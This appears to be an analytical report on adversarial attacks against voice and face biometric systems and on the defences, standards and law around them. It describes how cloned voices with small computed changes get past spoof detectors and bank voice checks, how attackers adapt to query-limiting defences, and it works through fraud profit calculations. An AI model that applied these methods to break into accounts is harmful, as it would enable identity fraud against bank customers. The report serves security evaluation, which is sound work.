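Early black-box attacks targeted the verifier alone. The best known is FakeBob, from *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen and colleagues, 2021). It starts with a recording of someone other than the victim and looks for a small change that raises the similarity score. FakeBob doesn't have access to the model's gradient, so it estimates the gradient by submitting many copies with different random noise and comparing their scores. A three-second recording contains 48,000 numbers, so this takes many queries, 10,000 or more according to *Scores Know Bob's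 Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

FakeBob's changes also left traces in the recordings. *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) proposed detecting them by measuring high-frequency energy in moments without speech. Kassis and Hengartner report that, in the FakeBob study's listening test, 54% of participants thought the original recordings and those altered strongly enough to work over the air came from different people.

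Hwang and colleagues reduced the number of queries by searching through voices instead of raw sound. They retrained a text-to-speech model to turn templates into speech, much as the inverse models in the face attacks turn templates into pictures. A FakeBob-style search over templates needed about 800 queries on average at the stricter of two thresholds, compared with 13,600 for a search over the sound itself. Both searches succeeded for all 100 target recordings on each of five open verifiers.

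Their second attack uses the same linear equations as the 100-query face attack, with a fixed set of 50 recordings. At the equal-error threshold, it got past the five verifiers for 62% to 92% of targets. At the stricter threshold, its success rate was 17% to 60%, and it fell to 4% and 17% on two Chinese verifiers. The face attack remained much more effective at a strict threshold.

Neither attack needs a recording of the victim, but both need scores against the victim's enrolled voice. Hwang and colleagues argue that some services send the score to the app even when the screen shows only a decision, and that an attacker can inspect a verifier that runs on their own phone. A bank that withholds scores and locks the account after six failures would stop both attacks. The researchers did not try to defeat a liveness check and ran only one small test with a spoof detector.

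### Why a clone needs only a small change

Kassis and Hengartner tested voice clones from a public research dataset, and different verifiers accepted between 60% and nearly 100% of them. Thirteen open spoof detectors accepted only 2% to 4%. An attacker can instead compute a change to their own voice that fools a verifier, but they need access to the model's internals, thousands of queries, or an attack on a surrogate model that happens to transfer. The altered voice also still sounds like the attacker to anyone at the bank who later listens to the call.

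An attacker who combines a voice clone with a small adversarial change can use the clone to supply the victim's identity, which is different for every victim and hard to compute without access to the verifier. The small change then only has to remove signs of synthetic speech, which are much the same for everyone. Synthetic speech tends to have silences without breath, microphone hiss or the faint echo of a room, and cloning tools can also leave noise at particular frequencies.

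Kassis and Hengartner reasoned that if all spoof detectors rely on certain signs of cloned speech, an attacker can remove those signs without knowing which detector a bank uses. Most of their changes are ordinary sound processing with no search. The last step uses a verifier the attacker owns to compute a change that makes the clone more similar to real recordings of the victim. They found that this also made several spoof detectors more likely to accept the clone.

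The change has to stay small because the same audio must also pass the verifier and the speech recogniser. If the change distorts the voice too much, the clone stops matching the victim, and if it blurs the words, the phrase check fails.

### Six attempts, and a phone line

Kassis and Hengartner listened to a few thousand voice clones and picked 474, of 48 people, for their quality. They tested these against 14 spoof detectors, five verifiers and two commercial speech recognisers. One of the verifiers, Amazon Connect Voice ID, was a commercial product and had no spoof detector of its own at the time. The table shows some of their results for an attacker with six attempts.

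| Spoof detector | Verifier | Unaltered clone | Altered clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | Open x-vector model | 10.82% | 99.33% |
| MCG | Amazon Voice ID | 3.78% | 91.95% |
| Wav2Vec | Open x-vector model | 10.82% | 42.78% |
| Wav2Vec | Amazon Voice ID | 8.67% | 16.49% |
| RawDarts | Amazon Voice ID | 5.05% | 15.55% |
| LCNN | Amazon Voice ID | 3.78% | 9.55% |

The 99% in the paper's abstract is the result for MCG, the detector that Kassis and Hengartner's changes fooled most often. They describe the 15.55% for RawDarts as the result against the strongest combination, but their table has lower figures, including 9.55% for LCNN.

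All of these percentages are calculated. The researchers measured the share of clones that passed the detector and the verifier together, then multiplied it by 0.86 to allow for the speech recognisers, which they had tested on only 25 recordings. If p is the resulting chance for one attempt, the chance of getting in within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Success rates of 99.33% and 9.55% over six attempts correspond to about 57% and 1.7% per attempt if the attempts are independent, as the formula assumes. Kassis and Hengartner justify this assumption by noting that an attacker can switch cloning tools and training recordings between attempts. But if a detector is good at spotting clones of one particular voice, the six attempts will tend to fail together, and the true six-attempt rates will be lower.

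In the telephone test, the audio was sent through a call to a number on Amazon's call-centre service and recorded there. A phone line carries only the lower half of the frequencies in the original files. Eight of the detectors still worked well enough to test. The best, Wav2Vec, accepted 1.52% of the unaltered clones and 6.03% of the altered ones. The other seven accepted 8% to 14% of the unaltered clones and 22% to 57% of the altered ones. At a 6.03% acceptance rate, six independent calls would give a 31% chance of getting past Wav2Vec at least once, but the caller would still have to pass the verifier and the phrase check.

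Telephone voice checks are also simpler to attack than banking apps. With an app, attackers have to inject the sound behind the microphone of a phone they control and may need the victim's PIN to set up the app, while a call requires neither.

Kassis and Hengartner also asked 20 online workers to judge whether pairs of recordings came from the same person, as a bank's investigator might have to. The workers said the speakers were different in 18% of pairs of genuine recordings from one person, 30% of pairs with an unaltered clone, and 50% of pairs with an altered clone. The researchers regard 50% as no better than guessing, but the workers rejected altered clones almost three times as often as genuine recordings, so a human review would catch some of them.

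### Trying until something works

In *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)*, by Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), the attacker clones the victim's voice from as little as ten seconds of speech and submits the clone repeatedly, with a different change each time. SMIA alters only the quiet parts of the sound, by silencing them or filling them in to match the louder parts around them. An optimiser uses the system's replies to earlier attempts to choose which quiet parts to alter and how many.

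The table lists success rates against pairs of open models for two sets of voice clones. One set was made from audiobook recordings with a current cloning tool, and the other came from a 2019 research dataset.

| Verifier | Spoof detector | Audiobook clones | 2019 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-vectors | RawNet2 | 100% | 97% |
| X-vectors | RawGAT-ST | 100% | 93% |
| X-vectors | RawPC-Darts | 92.5% | 82% |
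| DeepSpeaker | RawNet2 | 93.5% | 59% |
| DeepSpeaker | RawGAT-ST | 93.5% | 71% |
| DeepSpeaker | RawPC-Darts | 66.5% | 30% |

Kamel and colleagues summarise their success rate as at least 82% against combined systems, but it was that high only with X-vectors. They attribute the lower rate with DeepSpeaker to a conflict between the two tests, since changes large enough to fool RawPC-Darts also moved the voice too far from the victim's.

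Against verifiers alone, SMIA succeeded in 97.5% of attempts with DeepSpeaker, 98% with Microsoft's commercial Azure service and 100% with X-vectors. Most of this success comes from the voice clone, so these figures are weak evidence that SMIA's changes to it help. Kassis and Hengartner's x-vector verifier accepted 99.79% of their clones without any changes.

The number of tries matters more. SMIA allows up to 100 tries in each of three modes, and it needed 21.6 on average against spoof detectors alone. A bank that locks accounts after six failures would usually stop the attack before it succeeded. Kamel and colleagues write that SMIA also works when the system replies only yes or no, but then every failure scores zero, so the optimiser gets no information about which failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

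Their comparison with Kassis and Hengartner is also unreliable. They list the older method at 14.25% against RawGAT-ST and 9.67% against RawPC-Darts, both with x-vectors. In Kassis and Hengartner's table, those are six-attempt results for unaltered clones, and the first belongs to a different verifier. Altered clones reached 48.04% and 58.42% with the x-vector model.

The tests of realistic conditions simulated a room and an internet phone line. The attack succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time, no less often than with clean files. But these tests covered only the verifiers, and noise and compression are most likely to wipe out the quiet details that SMIA changes to fool the spoof detector. The simulations therefore don't show whether SMIA can still fool the detector under these conditions, which is the harder task.

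### Through a real loudspeaker

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) recorded attacks in a real room. Their dataset, AdvSV 2.0, has 629,735 recordings totaling about 800 hours. They altered speech so that a verifier would accept it as another person's, played most of it through three loudspeakers costing $50 to $300, and recorded it on three phones costing $310 to $900.

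When submitted as files, the altered recordings always fooled the verifier the researchers had used to compute them. Recordings made with one surrogate verifier fooled other verifiers 11% to 78% of the time, and those made with three surrogates at once succeeded 67% to 89% of the time.

Playing the sound aloud cut the success rate of white-box attacks on RawNet from 100% to 33.5%, while those on ECAPA, a widely used verifier, still worked every time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to RawNet working directly on the raw recording, where small distortions matter more. They then trained a network to imitate what the loudspeakers and phones do to a sound and included it in the search. This doubled the success rate on RawNet to 66.9%. For attacks on ECAPA using only other models as surrogates, it raised the rate from 57.8% to 75.8%.

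These results are good for an attacker, but the test conditions were favourable. The phone was 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio, and the verifier was used without a spoof detector. Some spoof detectors are designed to detect recordings played through a loudspeaker.

### One signal for any recording

An attacker who wants to disguise live speech has no time to compute a new change for every sentence. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) computed a single signal that the attacker can add to any recording. The signal is meant to make a speaker recogniser identify the speaker as a chosen person and to make a speech recogniser transcribe the words incorrectly.

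In a test with 81 people enrolled, the signal made six speaker recognition models identify the speaker as the chosen person at least 99.9% of the time. Sun and colleagues computed the signal without using three of those models. The signal also spoiled 84% of transcripts on the commercial services of Tencent and Alibaba, and 60% on iFlytek's. A transcript counted as spoiled if its character error rate was at least 50%. The speaker test was easier for an attacker than verification because the models had to choose someone from a list, as in the 2016 glasses test.

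The added signal had about five times the power of the speech. Software that predicts listeners' ratings scored the resulting audio 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues call this superior imperceptibility, but that is true only in comparison with louder attacks on speech recognition. They didn't play the signal over the air.

It is also hard to see who would want both effects. The researchers explain that a voice assistant obeys only if it recognises the speaker and understands the command. Their signal gets the attacker recognised as the owner but makes the command unintelligible to the assistant.

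### Changes that hide the speaker

Some people instead want recordings that software can't link to them. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (Park and Kim, 2026) presents masked energy perturbation (MEP) as a way to protect voice privacy. MEP raised the equal error rates of three open verifiers from 0.01–6.38% to 42–44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

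Older methods did almost as well, at 40% to 43%, but MEP has better sound quality. On a standard scale that ends at about 4.5, the better version of MEP scored 3.77, compared with 2.61 for the simplest older method and 3.69 for the best older one. Park and Kim give conflicting accounts of why. They write in their conclusion that MEP changes quiet parts of the speech, but their formulas keep the change only where the speech is loud, which is where masking would hide it. The attack is white-box, so it doesn't yet protect a speaker from software they can't inspect.

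A recording can also lose its speaker's identity by accident. Dar and colleagues tried 16 target phrases, and recordings altered to target "yes" or "open the door" still matched their speakers every time. For the longest phrases, which were nonsense sentences full of difficult consonants, the verifiers matched only 44% to 75% of altered recordings to the right person. Longer targets need a louder change, and sounds such as "sh" and "f" were affected most. An attacker who hides a command in the owner's own speech therefore has to keep it short if the device also checks the voice.

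### If the attacker already has the voice

Most impersonation attacks compute a change that brings the attacker's voice closer to the victim's enrolment recording. In *Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System* (2025), Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues object that an attacker who has that recording could simply play it to a text-independent verifier, which would accept it unchanged. The AdvSV 2.0 attacks are open to this objection because their search takes the enrolment recording as an input.

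The objection is strongest for a verifier that works alone and accepts any words. A random phrase or a detector of replayed speech makes the old recording useless, so the attacker has a reason to manufacture new speech. Hwang and colleagues avoid the objection by assuming that the attacker has no recording, but their attack needs the verifier's scores instead.

Sankala and colleagues argue that a fixed passphrase makes for a more realistic attack. An attacker can often record a victim in ordinary conversation but will rarely hear them say the passphrase. The researchers attacked a verifier that combines voice and phrase in one template, so that the right person saying the wrong words fails. They took several recordings of the victim saying other things and looked for a change v to the attacker's recording x that solves this problem:

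minimise the sum, over the victim's recordings, of max(τ − score, −k)

Here τ is the decision threshold, k is a safety margin, and each score compares x + v with one of the recordings. A term stops falling once its score exceeds the threshold by k. The researchers reasoned that if the altered sound resembles the victim saying many different things, it should also resemble the victim saying the passphrase.

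The test covered 62 speakers with ten passphrases each. The verifier accepted 64.28% of comparisons when the attack started from the victim's own voice saying the wrong words, 60.52% when it started from an impostor saying the right phrase, and 42.12% when it started from an impostor saying the wrong phrase. The changes to the audio were faint, with about a thousandth of the power of the speech or less. "Okay Google" was among the harder passphrases to attack, while a sentence about cupcakes and ice cream at birthday parties was highly vulnerable.

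This attack is also white-box and depends on the single template. If a separate speech recogniser checked the phrase, as in Kassis and Hengartner's strict system, it would probably still detect that the words were wrong. An attacker who knows the passphrase could more easily clone the victim's voice from the same conversations and have the clone say it, so the computed change is most useful when the phrase is secret.

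### What a plain clone achieves

Before computing any alterations to a cloned voice, an attacker would want to know whether the clone is enough by itself. Unaltered clones often fooled Amazon Voice ID in 2023. The service accepted 69.15% of Kassis and Hengartner's clones on the first try, but only 65.3% after they had altered them. It had no spoof detector for the alterations to fool.

Kamel and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a basic voice-morphing tool, given a few minutes of the victim's speech, got past automatic verification 80% to 90% of the time. Cloning has since become easier. Kassis and Hengartner estimated that a good clone needed about 15 minutes of speech, which an attacker could get from social media or a recorded meeting. They also mention tools that needed just five seconds, but these fooled human listeners only about half the time.

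The computed attacks ask for more tries or more access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Tries per victim | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clone, Amazon Voice ID | Minutes of the victim's speech | 1 | 69% |
| Unaltered clone, verifier with spoof detector and phrase check | The same | 6 | 0% to 22% |
| Altered clone, same systems (Kassis and Hengartner) | The same | 6 | 10% to 99% |
| SMIA, verifier with spoof detector | Ten seconds of speech | Up to 300 | 30% to 100% |
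| Fixed queries, verifier alone (Hwang and colleagues) | Scores, but no speech | 50 | 4% to 92% |

A spoof detector therefore gives an attacker more reason to alter a clone than a better verifier does, because a clone that works most of the time without the detector usually fails with it. Even so, an attacker who doesn't mind whose account they open could keep using unaltered clones. With five of the 14 detectors paired with Voice ID, the success rate for six attempts was 3.78%. At that rate, attacks on 100 customers would get into about four accounts. The attacker would need speech from all 100, and a bank might notice so many failures.

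Amazon added a spoof detector to Voice ID after Kassis and Hengartner reported their findings, but the two researchers did not test it. They had also written to two other suppliers, Aculab and ID R&D, about testing those companies' detectors and received no reply. According to Hwang and colleagues, the major providers had restricted or banned academic tests of their speaker verification by early 2025, and the team's own request for permission failed. As a result, all of these studies measured their success rates against spoof detectors on open research models.

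## How well defences have held up in tests

Defenders can retrain the network, clean the input, reject inputs that look altered, limit what outsiders learn from the system, or add checks on the camera and the person. How well these defences do in tests depends largely on what the attacker knew. An unaware attacker uses the unprotected network to compute a change to the input, then submits the altered input to the protected one. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and accounts for it when searching for a change.

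### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it is still learning. For each training photo, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photo:

minimise, over the weights: the average over all photos of (the largest error that any change up to ε can cause)

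Searching for adversarial changes to each photo makes training slow. *RobFR* (2020), an early benchmark for face recognition, allowed changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps and used nine gradient steps per photo. Each weight update therefore needed about ten gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training made attacks harder. An attacker with full access to the model typically had to change pixels by one or two brightness steps to dodge a match by an ordinary model, and by about ten to dodge one by an adversarially trained model. But the adversarially trained models judged only 85% to 91% of the LFW photo pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary models scored above 99%, even when the researchers compressed or randomly resized the pictures first.

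The drawback is greater at a stricter threshold. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) attacked four adversarially trained models from the RobFR library, with each threshold set at a false match rate of one in 1,000. They used artificial faces, some made using scores from the target model and some made without them. They also attacked a model with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter its decision. The ranges in the table cover five groups of artificial faces, such as faces of women or of Black people.

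| Model | Genuine pairs accepted | Attack with scores | Attack by transfer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with PGD, ArcFace | 38.88% | 0% | 0.46% to 3.95% |
| Trained with PGD, CosFace | 28.47% | 0% | 0.15% to 1.19% |
| Trained with TRADES, ArcFace | 12.84% | 0% | 0.88% to 12.20% |
| Trained with TRADES, CosFace | 51.90% | 0% | 0.43% to 2.18% |
| Certified robustness | 83.97% | 75.65% to 91.18% | 11.60% to 39.34% |

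PGD and TRADES are two common methods of adversarial training. All four models trained this way resisted the score-based attack, but they also rejected 48% to 87% of genuine pairs, too many for a bank or airport. At looser thresholds, chosen for the best overall accuracy, they accepted 60% to 88% of genuine pairs but also 7% to 17% of strangers, and the transfer attack succeeded up to 83% of the time against one of them.

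The certified model stayed usable, but the attack succeeded against it. The attack did not violate the model's guarantee, which covers small changes to an existing photo, because the attackers generated entirely new faces.

The researchers suspect that the adversarially trained models resisted the attacks because their scores differ so much from those of the ordinary model the attackers used as a surrogate. The attackers had not adapted to the defence. An attacker who did could download an adversarially trained model from the same public library and use that as the surrogate instead.

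Training a model to resist attacks also tends to protect it only against the kind of attack used in training. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues retrained five face models by placing computed rectangles on the training photos, a method that had worked well against adversarial glasses. Simulated face masks printed with a coloured grid still let people dodge recognition more than 70% of the time on four of the models. On the fifth, FaceNet, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but helped considerably less against glasses and stickers.

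### Cleaning the input

Another approach processes every input before it reaches the network, which stays unchanged. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested this with neural audio codecs, networks that compress speech heavily and then rebuild it. The rebuilt speech is meant to keep the words but lose the attacker's changes.

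A codec of this kind describes each moment of sound by choosing patterns from a series of fixed lists. It takes the nearest pattern in the first list, subtracts it, and looks in the next list for the pattern nearest to what is left:

qₖ = the pattern in list k nearest to rₖ, and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

The codec needs enough lists to preserve the speech but few enough to remove the attack. The table shows word error rates for attackers who were unaware of the defence and changed each number in the recording by at most a thousandth of its maximum value. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

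| Recording and cleaning | Whisper | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech, no cleaning | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| Attack, no cleaning | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Attack, MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Attack, Opus (an ordinary codec) | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Attack, EnCodec | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Attack, DAC | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Attack, Mimi | 8.94% | 5.17% |

The three neural codecs removed most of the damage. MP3 and Opus made Wav2Vec 2.0 worse than no cleaning at all.

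Prescott and colleagues then tested an attack adapted to the codecs. A codec is hard to attack because a tiny change in the sound usually doesn't change which pattern the codec chooses, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Attackers commonly get around this by running the codec but calculating the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged. Even with changes five times as large, this attack left Whisper's error rate at about 7% with each neural codec, whereas changes of that size had produced 77% without a codec.

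That result looks like strong evidence for the defence, but the attack's own records showed that its search had made little progress. The researchers therefore replaced each choice of a pattern, during the search only, with a blend of all the patterns in the list. The weight of pattern j depends on its distance dⱼ from the sound:

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ²/τ) / (sum of the same expression over the whole list)

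Suppose a list has two patterns, with squared distances 1 and 2. At τ = 1 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so a small change in the sound shifts the blend and gives the attacker a usable gradient. At τ = 0.1 the nearer pattern has a weight of 0.99995, which is close to the codec's real behaviour of choosing only that pattern. The attacker starts with the higher τ and lowers it gradually.

This attack caused many more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of lists. The moderate settings that had looked best against unaware attackers largely lost their advantage. Since the researchers did not tune the attack to each codec, a more persistent attacker might do better. All of these attacks aimed to spoil the transcript, so the results do not show how well codecs stop a hidden command.

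Cleaning has given mixed results for faces too. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams defended face recognition against attacks computed on the public ArcFace model. The attackers knew nothing of the defences. The winning matcher blurred each picture before recognising it. This cut the success rate of one computed impersonation attack to 6.1%, but drawing a grid of black lines over the face defeated the matcher 71% of the time, and corrupting the most important digits of the pixel values defeated it 82% of the time. Neither of these attacks needs a gradient or a surrogate model. Across all attacks, the winner failed 30.8% of the time. The adversarially trained entry came last, with an equal error rate of 39% on unaltered pictures.

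### Detecting altered inputs

A detector leaves the matcher unchanged and refuses suspicious inputs. In the same competition, the best detector missed 0.19% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. At a busy airport, the false alarms would matter more than the missed attacks. If 10,000 travellers pass through and one uses an altered image, staff would have to deal with about 347 false alarms and one real one. Another entry wrongly flagged only 0.43% of clean pictures but missed 8.73% of altered ones, mainly because it could not recognise the grid of black lines.

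For voices, Wang and colleagues used their AdvSV 2.0 recordings to test a detector. They trained it on genuine speech alone, to avoid teaching it the quirks of known attacks. The detector learns a sphere, with centre c and radius R, that encloses the templates of genuine recordings, and flags any recording that falls outside:

distance from c > R

The detector's equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier method. The earlier method cleans a recording and measures how much the speaker score changes, so it works best when the attacker has targeted the same speaker model that the method uses.

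The average combines very different results for different kinds of genuine speech. The new detector wrongly flagged 2.6% of audiobook recordings and 19.9% of YouTube recordings, which have more noise and more varied microphones. A version trained on audiobooks and not adjusted for other sources had flagged 65.7% of the YouTube speech. Calls to a bank sound more like the YouTube recordings than the audiobooks, but the researchers did not test speech over telephone lines.

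Every attack in AdvSV 2.0 targeted a speaker model and ignored the detector. An attacker with a copy of the detector could put both in one search:

maximise: speaker score − λ × max(distance from c − R, 0)

The penalty is zero once the recording is inside the sphere, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to getting it there. Whether this would work against Wang and colleagues' detector is an open question that the 11.2% does not answer.

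The same problem explains many reversals in this field. A defence that blocks the gradient, as a codec does, stops the usual search for changes that would fool the system, but does not remove those changes. A detector that has learned to separate known attacks from normal inputs has not been tested against an attacker who tries to make attacks look normal. In both cases the researcher has measured the failure of one particular search, and an attacker can choose another. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) makes the related point that researchers can reliably measure the trade-off between resisting attacks and handling ordinary inputs only if the attacker adapts.

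### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Attackers who learn from a system's answers usually send many almost identical inputs, so a service can record recent inputs and refuse any that closely resemble an earlier one. Blacklight, a leading defence of this type, turns segments of each picture into short codes and rejects the picture if too many codes match those of an earlier query.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, confirmed that Blacklight stopped ordinary query attacks completely, then designed attacks that adapt to the rejections. The attacker first sends inputs with varying amounts of noise to learn how different two pictures must be to avoid rejection. The attacker then keeps later queries just that far apart and replaces any that the service refuses. These changes raised the success rate of attacks on four such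 defences from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a check on the system's answers. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the answers are related over time, whereas neighbouring frames from a security camera look alike without being chosen this way. The new detector caught up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for a leading earlier detector. It also held up against Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack, but that attack predates the check on answers and was not designed to get around it. Both teams worked with general image classifiers, so the exact rates may not hold for face matching.

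Neither check is well suited to catching an attack that sends a single fixed batch of 100 dissimilar faces. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, such an attack fooled Rekognition more than 93% of the time at its default threshold of 80. A service might notice if an attacker reused the batch for many victims.

Hiding the scores helps more. In one test on Rekognition, the five versions of the attack matched 92% to 99% of targets at a threshold of 80, and 9% to 41% at a threshold of 99, when the attackers could see the scores. When they couldn't and had to rely on their own models, the rates fell to 22% to 63% at 80 and 1% to 7% at 99. These attackers already had a photo of the target, so they could still succeed without the scores, and insiders could still read scores hidden from other users.

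Locking an account after a few failures would usually stop SMIA and other attacks that refine their input over repeated attempts. According to Lee and colleagues, attacks that get only a yes or no from the system need up to tens of thousands of queries. A lock does little against an attacker who already has one good input, or who tries a few times on each of many accounts.

### Checks on the camera, the app and the person

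Liveness checks may look for depth, skin texture or a response to a prompt. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes a test at the Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences of a cheap presentation attack, a face printed on a T-shirt. Eight people wore 100 different shirts, and three open face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time. If the wearer covered their own face or tilted their head, a recognition system would probably match the printed face.

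The researchers' defence compares the position of each face with the position of the body, since a printed face sits on the chest. It made no mistakes on their 1,600 or so attack images and 152 genuine presentations, but with so few genuine cases, the false alarm rate could still be about 2%. The wearers also did not try to evade the check. Someone who knew how it worked might crouch behind a held-up shirt so that the printed face appeared where a head should be. Attackers who used reflected faces or coloured light got past other liveness checks.

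Injection checks are meant to establish where the picture came from. An app can test whether someone has tampered with the phone, look for software that imitates a camera, or flash random colours on the screen and check that they appear on the face in the video. Suppliers often announce that a product has passed an injection test without publishing how many attacks got through, so there is no good public figure to compare with the liveness results.

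An attack can succeed even when both checks work perfectly, if it alters the picture on file rather than the face shown to the camera. Kim, Paik and colleagues altered their own selfies and used them as profile pictures to register on a popular dating app. A live person then passed the app's real-time check, and the app gave the account a verification badge, although the face in the profile differed from that person in obvious ways, such as gender.

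Human reviewers may notice such differences. In the test by Kassis and Hengartner, listeners rejected 50% of altered voice clones but also 18% of genuine pairs. If a bank sent 1,000 calls to reviewers this accurate and one was an attack, they would wrongly reject about 180 customers and have an even chance of catching the attacker. The 50% figure may overstate how many attacks reviewers would catch, because the clones were made to fool software, and an attacker who expected a reviewer could pick the most convincing clone.

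### When several layers fail together

Suppose an attack beats the matcher 90% of the time, the liveness check 10% of the time and the reviewer 50% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the attack beats all three in

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045

or 4.5% of attempts. Over six independent attempts, the attacker's chance rises to about 24%.

The multiplication works only if getting past one layer tells us nothing about the chance of getting past the next. Quality is one reason to doubt this. Imagine that half the attackers have excellent masks and half have poor ones. The excellent masks pass the liveness check 19% of the time and the reviewer 90% of the time, while the poor ones pass 1% and 10% of the time. The averages are still 10% and 50%. But the chance of beating all three layers is now

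0.9 × (½ × 0.19 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7%, and nearly all the successes belong to the attackers with good masks. In the worst case, every attack that passes the liveness check also passes the other two layers, and the rate is 10%. A reviewer who has already seen the software report a match may also be inclined to agree with it, which links those two layers.

Changes that help an attack pass one layer of defence can also make it more likely to fail another. If 9% of portraits pass the liveness check, all of them lit in purple, and a reviewer rejects nine out of ten of those, only 0.9% pass both. Similarly, altering a voice clone to pass the spoof detector can make it less likely to pass the verifier.

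Published studies of attacks often don't measure how often an attack would get past all of a system's defences. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could combine the faces they reconstructed from Rekognition's scores with existing spoofing methods, but they did not test this. Kassis and Hengartner measured the success rate against two layers together, then multiplied it by the rate for the third. The only safe way to find the combined rate is to send the same attempts through the whole system.

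### What standards and the law ask for

Part 3 of ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard for presentation attacks, requires laboratories to report the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine, calculated separately for each type of attack object, and the share of genuine presentations that it rejects. Tremoço and colleagues used both measures in their competition but ranked teams on pooled attacks, which made one detector's trouble with black lines look like a modest overall weakness. The standard sets no pass mark and covers only attacks at the camera or microphone.

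The European specification CEN/TS 18099, published in 2024, covers attacks that bypass the sensor. It separates the route into the system, such as software that imitates a camera, from the false content sent through it. A test plan has to cover both, because an app may catch a crude deepfake but miss a better one sent by the same route. The specification is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

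NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, warns that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. The taxonomy is guidance and doesn't set a test that systems must pass.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to address threats such as adversarial examples where appropriate. These duties now begin in December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so much will depend on technical standards and on how regulators interpret "appropriate".

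The list includes remote biometric identification, such as live searches of a crowd. It leaves out systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so Article 15 will not normally cover a bank's face or voice login. For remote identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive that rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

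A system can meet all of these requirements and still have weaknesses that nobody has tested for. Laboratories choose the objects used in presentation tests, and these need not include patterns computed against the product's own matcher. According to Tremoço and colleagues, NIST's large public evaluation of face recognition covers presentation attacks but does not explicitly address adversarial machine learning. Neither ISO/IEC 30107 nor CEN/TS 18099 covers the insertion of altered photos into enrolment records. The survey *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025) reports that the data used in liveness research are demographically biased and collected in controlled laboratory conditions, so a low average error rate may not apply to every group of users. A test result also applies only to the version tested, and may no longer hold if the supplier retrains the matcher or moves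 the threshold.

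## Why police, border and bank use gives people reasons to attack

A weakness does harm only if somebody has a reason to exploit it. Police forces, border agencies and banks create such reasons, because their systems help decide who goes to jail, who enters a country and who can move money. In economic terms, an attack pays when

p × G − C − q × F > V

Here p is the chance that the attack works, G is the gain if it does, C is the cost of preparing it, q is the chance that the attacker gets caught and F is the penalty. V is the value of the attacker's next best option, which may be a simpler trick or doing nothing.

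### Three attackers, with assumed numbers

Take a person whom the police want to arrest and who would count an arrest as a loss of 100. A van with live face recognition stands in their usual shopping street. In the 2022 London study, such software found 89% of volunteers, so suppose that walking past with a bare face means arrest 89% of the time. Suppose also that patterned glasses halve that figure, cost 1 unit, and carry a 10% chance of making an officer suspicious enough to stop the wearer. The glasses are then worth

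0.445 × 100 − 1 − 0.1 × 100 = 33.5

compared with walking past undisguised. But taking another street avoids the whole 89% risk. If the detour costs 2 units, it is worth 87. The glasses win only if staying away costs more than 55.5 units, which would make it more than half as bad as an arrest. They also have to work every time. Someone who passes ten such vans, with a 55.5% chance of getting by each one, escapes all ten about 0.3% of the time if the chances are independent.

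Kassis and Hengartner calculated that, over six attempts against Amazon's voice check paired with the spoof detector LCNN, an unaltered voice clone would get in 3.78% of the time and an altered one 9.55%. If a fraudster makes $5,000 from each account they get into, spends $50 per customer on a clone or $60 with the alterations, and faces an expected penalty of $100 per customer, the expected profit is about $39 per customer with the unaltered clone and about $318 with the altered one. If learning to make the alterations costs $20,000, the extra profit covers that after 72 customers.

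But the fraudster could phone customers and persuade them to read out a security code. If that worked 8% of the time and each call cost $10, the fraudster would earn $290 per customer without having to learn anything first. The altered clone would earn more in total only after more than 700 customers, and the bank would probably notice long before then. Altered clones got past MCG, the weakest detector in the same tests, 91.95% of the time, and against it the $20,000 would pay off by the fifth customer. The motive for a technical attack therefore depends heavily on how good the bank's detector is.

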